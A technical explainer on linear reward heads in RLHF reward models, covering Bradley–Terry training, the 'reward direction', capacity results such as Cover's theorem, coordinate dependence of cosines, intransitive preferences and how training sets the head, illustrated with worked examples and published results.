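# The linear reward head and what a "reward direction" can show about learned preference

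## How a reward model turns a response into one number

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers build them because most of what people want from a chatbot is hard to write down as a rule, but it is fairly easy to ask someone which of two answers is better. The reward model generalises from many thousands of these judgements to answers that nobody has compared.

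Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind most chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gave the method its familiar form and describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on example answers from hired contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on them. Finally, the language model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

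The reward model replaces the human judges in that last stage, and its errors pass into the finished assistant. Human preference is also noisy, as the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models in the same project matched the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time, about as often as a second contractor would have.

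### From text to a score

To score a two-sentence answer to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the software joins the prompt and answer into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with a special marker at the end. A learned table then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analysed Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, in which each vector has 4,096 numbers.

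The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Skywork model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026), so after ten layers the vector at a given position is the token's first vector plus twenty updates. This running sum is the hidden state, which interpretability researchers also call the residual stream.

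Before the output layer, a final normalisation rescales the sum to keep its overall size in a fixed range. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes this as an entry-by-entry rescaling of all the summed updates. Doubling the whole sum would also double the divisor, so the result would stay the same. This result is the final hidden state, h.

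There is a final hidden state at every token position, and the standard reward model uses only the last. The reason is that these networks run from left to right: each position receives information from itself and from earlier tokens, so only the last position can depend on the whole answer. The reward head, a single linear layer, turns that hidden state into the score:

r = w·h + b

Here w is a learned vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products.

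*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows the head's output at every token of one response, which ended with "leave me alone?". The output was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. The response's reward is the last of these, 0.65. The standard recipe discards the other outputs both in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains.

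Almost all of a reward model comes from an ordinary language model. Both have a backbone, the network that turns text into hidden states, but their last layers differ. A language model's last layer is a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with h gives that token's score as the next one in the text. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation lists a default vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix holds about 131 million weights. To make a reward model, a developer replaces that matrix with a single row, w, usually filled with random numbers at first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the typical construction, on backbones of 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

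Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes related models that produce an output at every token or at the end of each reasoning step, mostly for tasks with right and wrong answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call a model with a reward head an explicit reward model, as opposed to an implicit one, which derives the reward from the probabilities that a language model gives to the response.

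### Learning scores from choices

A contractor who compares two answers supplies a choice and no score, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A network's output can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then leaves a formula in which only the difference between the scores appears:

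P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for weights that make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

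loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher than the rejected one, and 0.69 when the scores tie. When the rejected response scores far higher, the loss is roughly equal to the gap between the scores. Most projects train the head and the backbone together, as *CRISP* (2026) does for reward models of cultural propriety built on two small Qwen3 language models. Some researchers prefer to freeze the backbone's weights and train only the head.

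Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, and (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) = r(A) − r(B). A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The bias b is one such constant, so it cancels out of the loss. OpenAI's researchers used theirs to shift the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged, which makes it risky to compare scores across prompts. Although the model learns from pairs, it scores responses individually in use, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out.

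With a linear head, the difference in scores is r(chosen) − r(rejected) = w·z, where z is the final hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The model ranks the pair correctly exactly when w·z is positive. Its accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is the share of unseen pairs it ranks correctly.

### The same arithmetic in three dimensions

With a hidden state of three numbers instead of 4,096, the whole calculation fits on paper. Let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1. Response A explains the blue sky in two clear sentences and has the final hidden state (1, 0.5, 0.5). Response B wanders through the history of optics for a page and has the final hidden state (0.5, 1, 0.5). The scores are

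r(A) = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5

r(B) = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0

The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model gives A an 82% chance of winning the comparison. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the contractor chose A and 1.70 if the contractor chose B. With A as the chosen response, the difference vector is z = (0.5, −0.5, 0), and w·z = 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is the same difference, calculated without b.

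A vector is an arrow with a length and a direction. The length of w is the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3. Dividing w by its length gives (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. This is the model's **reward direction**. Doubling w would double the difference in reward between A and B and raise the 82% to 95%, but it would not change the direction or the ranking of any set of responses.

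The **projection** of a hidden state onto w is its dot product with w, divided by the length of w. It measures how far the state extends along the reward direction. The projection is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 for A and 1 / 3 = 0.33 for B. Moving a hidden state at right angles to w doesn't change its projection, so a response with the hidden state (2, 2.5, 0.5) gets the same score as A, 1.5, even though the two states are far apart.

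The **cosine** of two vectors measures how closely their directions agree, whatever their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It equals the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, which for w and z is 1.5 / (3 × 0.71) = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine that would be small in three dimensions can be large in 4,096.

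A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a finished network's hidden states to test whether they contain information about some property. To probe for length, a researcher could collect the hidden states of several hundred responses, count the words in each response, and fit a vector p and a constant c so that p·h + c approximates the word count. Suppose p points along (0, 1, 0). Its cosine with w is −0.33, so moving a hidden state along p lowers the score. A linear probe has the same form as the reward head, but the network never uses the probe's output, and fitting the probe does not change the network's weights.

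**Principal components** require no labels. The first is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Adding two responses to the example, C at (0.75, 0.75, 0.6) and D at (0.75, 0.75, 0.4), makes the average of the four hidden states (0.75, 0.75, 0.5). A and B lie on opposite sides of that average along the direction (1, −1, 0), each at a distance of 0.35, while C and D differ from it only in the third number, by 0.1. The first principal component is therefore (1, −1, 0), with 93% of the variance, and the second is (0, 0, 1), with 7%. The hidden states don't vary along the third component. The signs are arbitrary, since (−1, 1, 0) describes the same line as (1, −1, 0). The first component has a cosine of 0.71 with w, but the calculation used neither w nor anyone's choice between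 responses.

### Preference as a direction

Several researchers have drawn conclusions about preference itself from this arithmetic. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start from the formula w·z. They observe that the vector w can capture preference in place of "a large set of model parameters", and conclude that "human preference can be interpreted as a direction in the d-dimensional space", where d is the number of entries in h. They then compute the principal components of many difference vectors and treat each component as a separate preference, matching some to qualities such as humour or safety. Nadaf builds a set of analysis tools around w and sees an advantage in this axis being "fixed by construction rather than chosen". Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences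 in Language Models*, study ordinary language models, which have no reward head. They fit a linear probe to predict which tasks a model would pick over others, and call the probe's weight vector the "preference vector".

The general claim is that a model with billions of parameters represents human preference along one direction, or a few. If this is true, an auditor could learn what a model rewards by studying a handful of vectors. A linear probe can test the claim because it can fail to predict preferences. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe picked the reply that people preferred in only about 61% of held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The score of a standard reward model, however, has to follow some direction, because its reward head has a single row even before training. In the Skywork model, that row holds about one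 in two million of the weights, and the layers before it do all the processing that distinguishes a clear answer from a rambling one. This leaves open how much of the claim follows from the architecture and how much has to be tested by experiment.

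## What the linear head guarantees before any experiment is run

Several properties of a reward direction follow from the formula r = w·h + b alone. They hold for every reward model with a linear head, even if the head's weights are still at their random initial values, so finding them in a particular model is not evidence of what that model learned.

### Four consequences of the formula

Every such model has a direction that orders responses by score. If |w| is the length of w and u = w/|w| is the reward direction, then

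r = |w| (u·h) + b

Both |w| and b are the same for every response, so the response whose hidden state has the larger component along u always gets the higher score, unless w = 0, in which case all responses get the same score. Even with random weights, the head would rank responses along one direction, though the ranking would be useless.

Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding a vector to a network's hidden state and measuring how the output changes. Adding v to the head's input gives

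w·(h + v) + b = r + w·v

Adding v to h changes the score by w·v, which does not depend on h. In the three-dimensional model with w = (2, −1, 2), adding (0.5, 0, 0) raises every score by exactly 1, from 1.5 to 2.5 for the clear answer A and from 0 to 1 for the rambling answer B. Adding twice as much raises every score by 2. A graph of reward against steering strength is therefore a straight line, whatever w and v are. Steering at an earlier layer does test whether the relationship is linear, because the later layers and the final normalisation can make it nonlinear.

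Changing the final hidden state in a direction at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Such directions span d − 1 of the d dimensions, or 4,095 of 4,096 in the Skywork model. The backbone could store a response's length, language and topic in these dimensions, and a probe could recover all three. A probe that detects politeness in the final hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model rewards politeness.

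A linear probe p·h + c predicts the model's own score exactly on every response, including those outside its training set, when p = w and c = b. Ordinary least squares finds this solution from d + 1 hidden states if they vary in all d dimensions. If they vary in fewer, it may find a vector other than w, but the probe still gives the same scores for states that differ from the training states only in those dimensions. A linear probe for human ratings, fitted to the same hidden states, is not guaranteed to be exact.

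### A complicated rule on a single axis

These guarantees apply only to the last step of the calculation. The formula doesn't limit what the backbone does before that step, so we can't infer from it whether the preferences are simple.

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to prefer responses with an even number of words, a rule under which adding any single word reverses the preference. The backbone learns to count words and sets the first entry of the final hidden state to +1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. With w = (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and b = 0, the model ranks every response with an even count above every response with an odd one. It has a reward direction and 4,095 dimensions that don't affect the score, steering at the head's input is exactly linear, and a probe recovers the score without error. The same construction works for any rule that the backbone can compute.

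Razin and colleagues trained a real model of roughly this kind. They put a linear head on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and taught it to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit each point exactly once. Each prompt described a network and each response listed its points in some order. In each pair, only the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle. The model correctly ranked every training pair and 98.0% of the test pairs. A single vector was enough to read out the result, even though checking a response requires the model to compare each step of the route with the connections in the prompt.

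A reward model can also have a reward direction when its training labels follow no rule. Suppose a researcher takes a set of human comparisons, tosses a coin for each one, and swaps the chosen and rejected responses whenever it lands heads. The labels then contain no information about what people prefer. A reward model trained on them would still have all four properties exactly, but would rank only about 50% of unseen pairs correctly.

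Luo and colleagues conclude that preference is a direction. This is true of their reward models, and it would be equally true of the word-counting and coin-toss models.

### Fitting the training pairs

With few enough training pairs, a linear head can reach 100% accuracy on them whatever the labels are. High training accuracy can therefore be weak evidence of a learned preference, even though a model with random weights wouldn't have it.

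With a frozen backbone, each training pair has a fixed difference vector z, and the head ranks the pair correctly when w·z is positive. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible labellings. The question is how many of these the head can fit by choosing w.

A linear head can usually fit all the pairs when there are at most d of them. If the difference vectors z are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the n equations w·z = 1 can be solved for the d entries of w. They can still be solved if the 1 is changed to −1 for any of the pairs, which reverses the order of those pairs.

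Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens beyond d. The theorem, which Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, state in full, requires the vectors to be in general position: every subset of d or fewer must be linearly independent. The number of labellings that some w fits is then

C(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1 choose 0) + C(n−1 choose 1) + … + C(n−1 choose d−1)]

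where C(m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from m. With d = 3 and six pairs, this gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 labellings.

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof starts with a labelling of n pairs that some w fits, then adds one more pair. If one of the fitting vectors is at right angles to the new difference vector, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new pair either order, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. If none is, it extends to only one. Requiring w to be at right angles to a given vector leaves d−1 dimensions, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings extend both ways. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step from C(1, d) = 2 gives the formula.

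The share of labellings that a head can fit is 1 for up to d pairs and exactly one half at 2d, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes. When d is large, the drop around 2d is very steep. For d = 4,096 the formula gives:

| Training pairs | Labellings that some w fits | Of those, labellings that leave the next pair's order open |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100% | over 99.9% |
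| 8,000 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 50% | 98.2% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% | 94% |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 69% |

The last column is C(n, d−1) divided by C(n, d), the share of fitted labellings that can be extended to a new pair with either label. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, call this ambiguous generalisation. A head fitted to 4,000 pairs is guaranteed perfect training accuracy, but for any new pair, some of the vectors that fit all 4,000 put the better answer first and others put it last.

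Larger datasets change this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the reward models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* on the Skywork collection, which has about 80,000 pairs. A linear head on 4,096 frozen features has practically no chance of fitting random labels for that many pairs, so a perfect fit to human labels would tell us something about the features. However, most developers also train the backbone, which lets the difference vectors move. One measure of how many labels a model can fit is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points to which it can give every possible labelling. The VC dimension is d for a linear rule in d dimensions, but Pastore and colleagues put it at around N log N for a deep network with N weights, which is far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset.

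Researchers disagree about how often difference vectors are in general position. Pastore and colleagues consider it a weak condition, since independent random vectors satisfy it with probability 1 if their distribution covers the whole space. Häberle and Bölcskei reply that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as real data tend to. If every difference vector lay in the same 100-dimensional subspace, in general position within it, the guarantee would shrink to 100 pairs and the halfway point to 200. Two contractors who disagree about the same pair also break the condition, because no w makes both w·z and w·(−z) positive. The table is therefore an upper limit for real data. If a frozen head couldn't fit 3,000 pairs, that would mean either the features had repeated structure or the labels contradicted each other.

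### The reward direction depends on the coordinates

The numbers in a hidden state are coordinates, and a different choice of coordinates can describe the same model. For any invertible matrix A,

r = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) + b

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, which leaves w·h. Changing the hidden states to Ah and the head to A⁻ᵀw therefore leaves every score as it was, but it can change the angles between vectors.

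In the three-dimensional example, let A halve the second coordinate. Response A moves from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25, 0.5), the head becomes (2, −2, 2), and the score is still 1.5. Suppose a probe for technical jargon has the weight vector (3, 4, 0), whose cosine with w is 0.13. In the new coordinates the probe becomes (3, 8, 0). Its output for every response is unchanged, but its cosine with the new w is −0.34. Nadaf's software for analysing reward models labels two reward terms "orthogonal" when their cosine is within 0.2 of zero and "in conflict" when it is below −0.3. By those thresholds, the label for jargon and reward would change from "orthogonal" to "in conflict" even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

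Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in small image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix before the last layer and its inverse after it. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, while the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical lists.

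Inserting a matrix adds a layer that a standard reward model doesn't have. In a standard model, the final hidden state comes from a normalisation, which limits the possible choices of A. RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its root-mean-square, which gives them all the same length, and then multiplies by learned factors called gains. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that once the gains are absorbed into the neighbouring weights, an engineer can rotate or reflect the embedding table, the other weight matrices and the head together without changing any output. This works because rotations and reflections preserve a vector's length, so it makes no difference whether they come before or after the division. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds that the hidden states can also be scaled by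 a common factor, which the normalisation removes. None of these changes affects cosines.

The gains make the cosine between w and h ill-defined, because multiplying one gain by 10 and dividing the matching entry of w by 10 stretches h along one axis without changing the score. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found the same freedom in recommender systems, which predict a user's tastes from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Rescaling the coordinates changed the cosines between items but not the predictions. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the training method is at fault, because keeping the vectors at length 1 during training would rule out most rescalings. This defence applies to the hidden states of an RMSNorm model before the gains are applied, but not after. A researcher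 who wants a well-defined cosine should therefore multiply each entry of w by its gain and compare the result with hidden states taken before the gains.

The individual entries of w are even less meaningful than its angles. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that the coordinates of an RMSNorm network can be reordered and any of their signs flipped without absorbing the gains, so coordinate 17 of one model may be minus coordinate 203 of an equivalent one. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so LayerNorm allows fewer changes. Sweeney finds that it permits reordering and flipping all the signs at once. Ashkboos and colleagues turn a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm one by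 moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which avoids this restriction.

Some quantities are the same in all coordinates. One is w·v, the change in score from moving a hidden state by v, because the matrices cancel there too. Another is the correlation between two outputs across a set of responses. Over responses A to D from the earlier example, the jargon probe's output has a correlation of −0.97 with the reward, both before and after halving the second coordinate. Cain discusses whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the hidden states equal variance in every direction. In whitened coordinates, the cosine between two weight vectors equals the correlation between their outputs. The cosine then depends on the chosen set of responses, but a researcher can at least report that choice.

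### Claims that can fail

A linear head has a reward direction by construction, but stronger claims about that direction need evidence. One such claim is that it predicts human judgements on unseen pairs. Random weights and shuffled labels both give about 50% accuracy, so anything reliably above that is information about the model and its data. If the backbone is frozen, the same accuracy would also show that the original language model already represented something close to human preference along a line, because training can't rearrange the hidden states to suit the head.

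The linear head does not guarantee that its reward direction will transfer to new kinds of text. Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, then tested them on paraphrased and translated responses and on mathematics and code. Models with a linear head usually beat implicit reward models on the paraphrases and translations, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

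It is harder to show that the direction represents something we can name, such as helpfulness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who sometimes choose by habit instead of weighing the two answers. Choices made by habit, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, can fit a set of Bradley–Terry scores perfectly. The resulting w would predict the judges' choices well, including unseen ones, but still rank some pairs the opposite way from how the judges would if they weighed both answers. To tell habit from considered judgement, a researcher needs pairs in which the two disagree.

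### A single score rules out circular preferences

The formula also assumes that the judges' preferences are transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The model's scores always have this property because numbers have an order.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a stronger assumption. It sets the odds of A beating B to exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes how the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this multiplication rule in 1955. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* states the condition in log-odds. A set of choice probabilities fits some Bradley–Terry reward exactly if and only if the log-odds add up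 to zero around every cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A.

Human choices can break this rule for sensible reasons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that people can be systematically intransitive when options have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, C, A, B on clarity and B, C, A on brevity, and a judge picks whichever answer is better on two of the three. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of these three pairs right.

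Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of such cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings of qualities like honesty and helpfulness. Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, got between 50.0% and 62.9% of the comparisons right. The researchers' own model got 100% on all four datasets. It gives each response a vector instead of a score, and compares two responses with a formula that changes sign when they are swapped. In the simplest version, with vectors of length 1 in a plane, the log-odds of A beating B are the sine of the angle from A's vector to B's. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time. The test comparisons came from the same datasets as the training ones, so the result shows what each kind of model can represent but not how common cycles are.

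The vector model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It averaged 82.3% against 74.9% with Gemma-2B, and 91.9% against 90.6% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. This is weak evidence for circular preferences, because most RewardBench prompts have only one pair of responses, and a single score can always order one pair correctly.

The assumption comes from giving each response one score, so it also applies to a non-linear head with one output. Some preference models instead take both responses as a single input and output a preference between them. These models can have a linear head, and therefore a direction, and still produce cycles.

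Training doesn't reveal when the assumption is false. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) reports that real comparison data frequently violate transitivity, and splits the comparisons into a part that fits a consistent ranking and a cyclic part. A Bradley–Terry reward can represent only the ranking. Minimising the loss on cyclic data still produces a w whose scores are transitive. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) lists the existence of a fixed utility for every response as the first assumption behind using the model on human annotations. A dataset with only one pair for each prompt can't contain a cycle among answers to the same prompt, so neither the data nor the trained model can show whether the judges' preferences were transitive.

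## How training sets the direction and reshapes the features beneath it

A linear reward head always gives a reward model a reward direction, w, but training determines where w points. With a frozen backbone, training can only fit w to the existing hidden states. If the backbone is trained too, the hidden states also change to fit w, so features that end up close to a line may result from the training method rather than reflect human preference.

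### What one comparison does to every other score

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which it falls fastest. For one pair with difference vector z, the loss is −log σ(w·z), and a step with learning rate η changes the head from w to

w + η σ(−w·z) z

The dot product of the added term with the hidden state h of any other response gives the change in that response's score:

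change in r = η σ(−w·z) (h·z)

Razin and colleagues derive this formula for a frozen backbone. The factor σ(−w·z) is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order, so a pair it already ranks correctly with high confidence has little effect. The factor h·z is the dot product of h with the chosen response's hidden state, minus its dot product with the rejected one's. The new response's score rises if this difference is positive and falls if it is negative. The wording of the new response affects the change only through its hidden state, h.

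In the three-dimensional example, w = (2, −1, 2), z = (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the contractor chose the clear answer A over the rambling answer B. The model already gives A an 82% chance of winning, so σ(−w·z) is 0.18. With η = 0.1, one step raises A's score by 0.0046 and lowers B's by the same amount. It also lowers the score of the response at (2, 2.5, 0.5) by 0.0046, although that response started with the same score as A. If the contractor had chosen B, the step would have been 4.5 times as large and in the opposite direction.

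### From the average comparison to the hardest ones

These steps add up, so the final w is the initial w plus a weighted sum of the training pairs' difference vectors. If w starts at zero, every pair initially has a weight of one half, so the first step on the whole dataset points along the average difference vector. Later steps give more weight to the pairs the model still gets wrong.

Many developers also penalise the length of w. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out the result for any quadratic penalty. In the simplest case, with a penalty of (λ/2)|w|², the minimum is at

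w = (1/λ) × the average over all pairs of σ(−w·z) z

The head is then an average of difference vectors, each weighted by the probability that the model gets the pair wrong. A large λ keeps w short and all the weights close to one half, so the reward direction is roughly that of the unweighted average.

The reward direction therefore summarises a particular set of comparisons, and a different set can produce a different direction with no visible loss of quality. Li and colleagues split a collection of image captions with deliberate errors into two halves and trained a head on each. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the errors in only one half. The two heads reached similar accuracy on a general benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations, which are descriptions of things the image doesn't show.

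Without a penalty, the loss has a minimum if no w ranks every training pair correctly, as is likely with 80,000 noisy pairs and 4,096 features. At that minimum, the weighted difference vectors sum to zero. If some w does rank every pair correctly, there is no minimum, because doubling that w doubles every score gap and lowers the loss further. The length of w then grows without limit, and only its direction can settle.

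Razin and colleagues use a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues to identify the direction in which it settles. It is the **maximum-margin separator**, the solution of

minimise |u|² subject to u·z ≥ 1 for every training pair

This direction maximizes the smallest projection of any difference vector onto it. Training reaches it because, once the gaps are large, each pair's weight σ(−w·z) is close to exp(−w·z), so a pair with a gap of 10 has less than 1% of the weight of a pair with a gap of 5. The pairs with the smallest gaps therefore supply almost all of each step and turn w towards their own difference vectors, until several pairs tie for the smallest gap. The final direction is a weighted sum of only the tied pairs' difference vectors.

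Suppose there are three pairs, with difference vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). Training from zero first moves the weights along the average of these vectors, (1.33, 1.67), which leans towards the second axis. The final direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, (1, 0.5), which leans towards the first axis because the pair there has the shorter difference vector. The separator's dot products with the three vectors are 1, 1 and 4.5. Removing the third pair would not change the final direction, because its dot product is well above the minimum of 1.

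In practice, a head may never get close to this limit. When a gap g is large, each step adds an amount roughly proportional to exp(−g), so the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a smallest gap of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. If training stops earlier, the head can lie anywhere between the average and the maximum-margin direction. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Li and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, and they note that this changes where a head settles.

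Part of w's random starting value can also remain after training. Every gradient step adds a multiple of some difference vector, so the part of the initial w at right angles to all of them never changes, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 features, that part lies in a space of at least 3,096 dimensions. The cosine between such a w and another vector would partly depend on the random seed.

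### What a linear head finds in frozen features

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences" and recommends judging the trained model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use. If the backbone is frozen, high held-out accuracy also shows that its features already separated better responses from worse ones.

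Razin and colleagues tested this in a simple case, using prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. The researchers computed a maximum-margin separator from the hidden states of the original responses, then applied it to paraphrases. It ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly in instruction-tuned models and about 97% in base models, so the features needed for this preference were almost fully present after pretraining.

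It is much easier to recognise whether text agrees with an image than whether the text is good. Li and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. The head on the smallest model had only 2,048 weights. They used no human preference labels. The chosen response was a caption from the web, and the rejected one was usually the same caption with an error, such as "a blue fence" where the fence was red.

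The head on the 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks of multimodal judgement. However, the same Qwen model did better when the researchers asked it to compare responses in words, scoring 64.6% on MMRB2, one of these benchmarks, against 59.9% for the linear head. The backbone therefore contained information about quality that this linear head didn't extract.

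Unlike a standard reward head, these heads average the hidden states of all the response's tokens and take them from an intermediate layer. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion one and 12 below in the two larger ones. In the 4-billion model, moving the head from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. A weak result from the final hidden state would therefore not show that a backbone lacks information about preference.

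The same experiments show why held-out pairs are a fair test only if the shortcuts available in the training set don't also work on them. Li and colleagues trained one head with captions of other images as the rejected responses. It reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned to use length and style. In another test, they trained heads with 540 combinations of settings. All scored at least 99.5% on pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, so that score didn't help them choose between the heads.

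Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, trained a nearly linear reward on the hidden states of three language models as they solved mathematics problems. The labels recorded whether each answer was correct, so the experiment concerns correctness and not taste. They used 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight attempts at each. At test time, each language model wrote up to 64 solutions per problem and the reward picked one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the picks were correct this often:

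| Model writing the solutions | One solution, no choice | Best of 64, chosen by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Best of 64, chosen by the hidden-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 53.4% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

The hidden-state reward had about 270,000 weights for Llama-3.1-8B, while the Skywork model has billions. But the hidden-state reward had the advantage of training on the same kind of problem, with solutions from the same language model. To check how much this mattered, Guo and colleagues gave Eurus, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, similar extra training. Eurus then averaged 50.8% on MATH across several numbers of candidate solutions, against 57.5% for the hidden-state reward. This result doesn't identify a single direction, because the reward uses all the layers and a learned gate gives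 some tokens more weight than others, which makes the final score non-linear.

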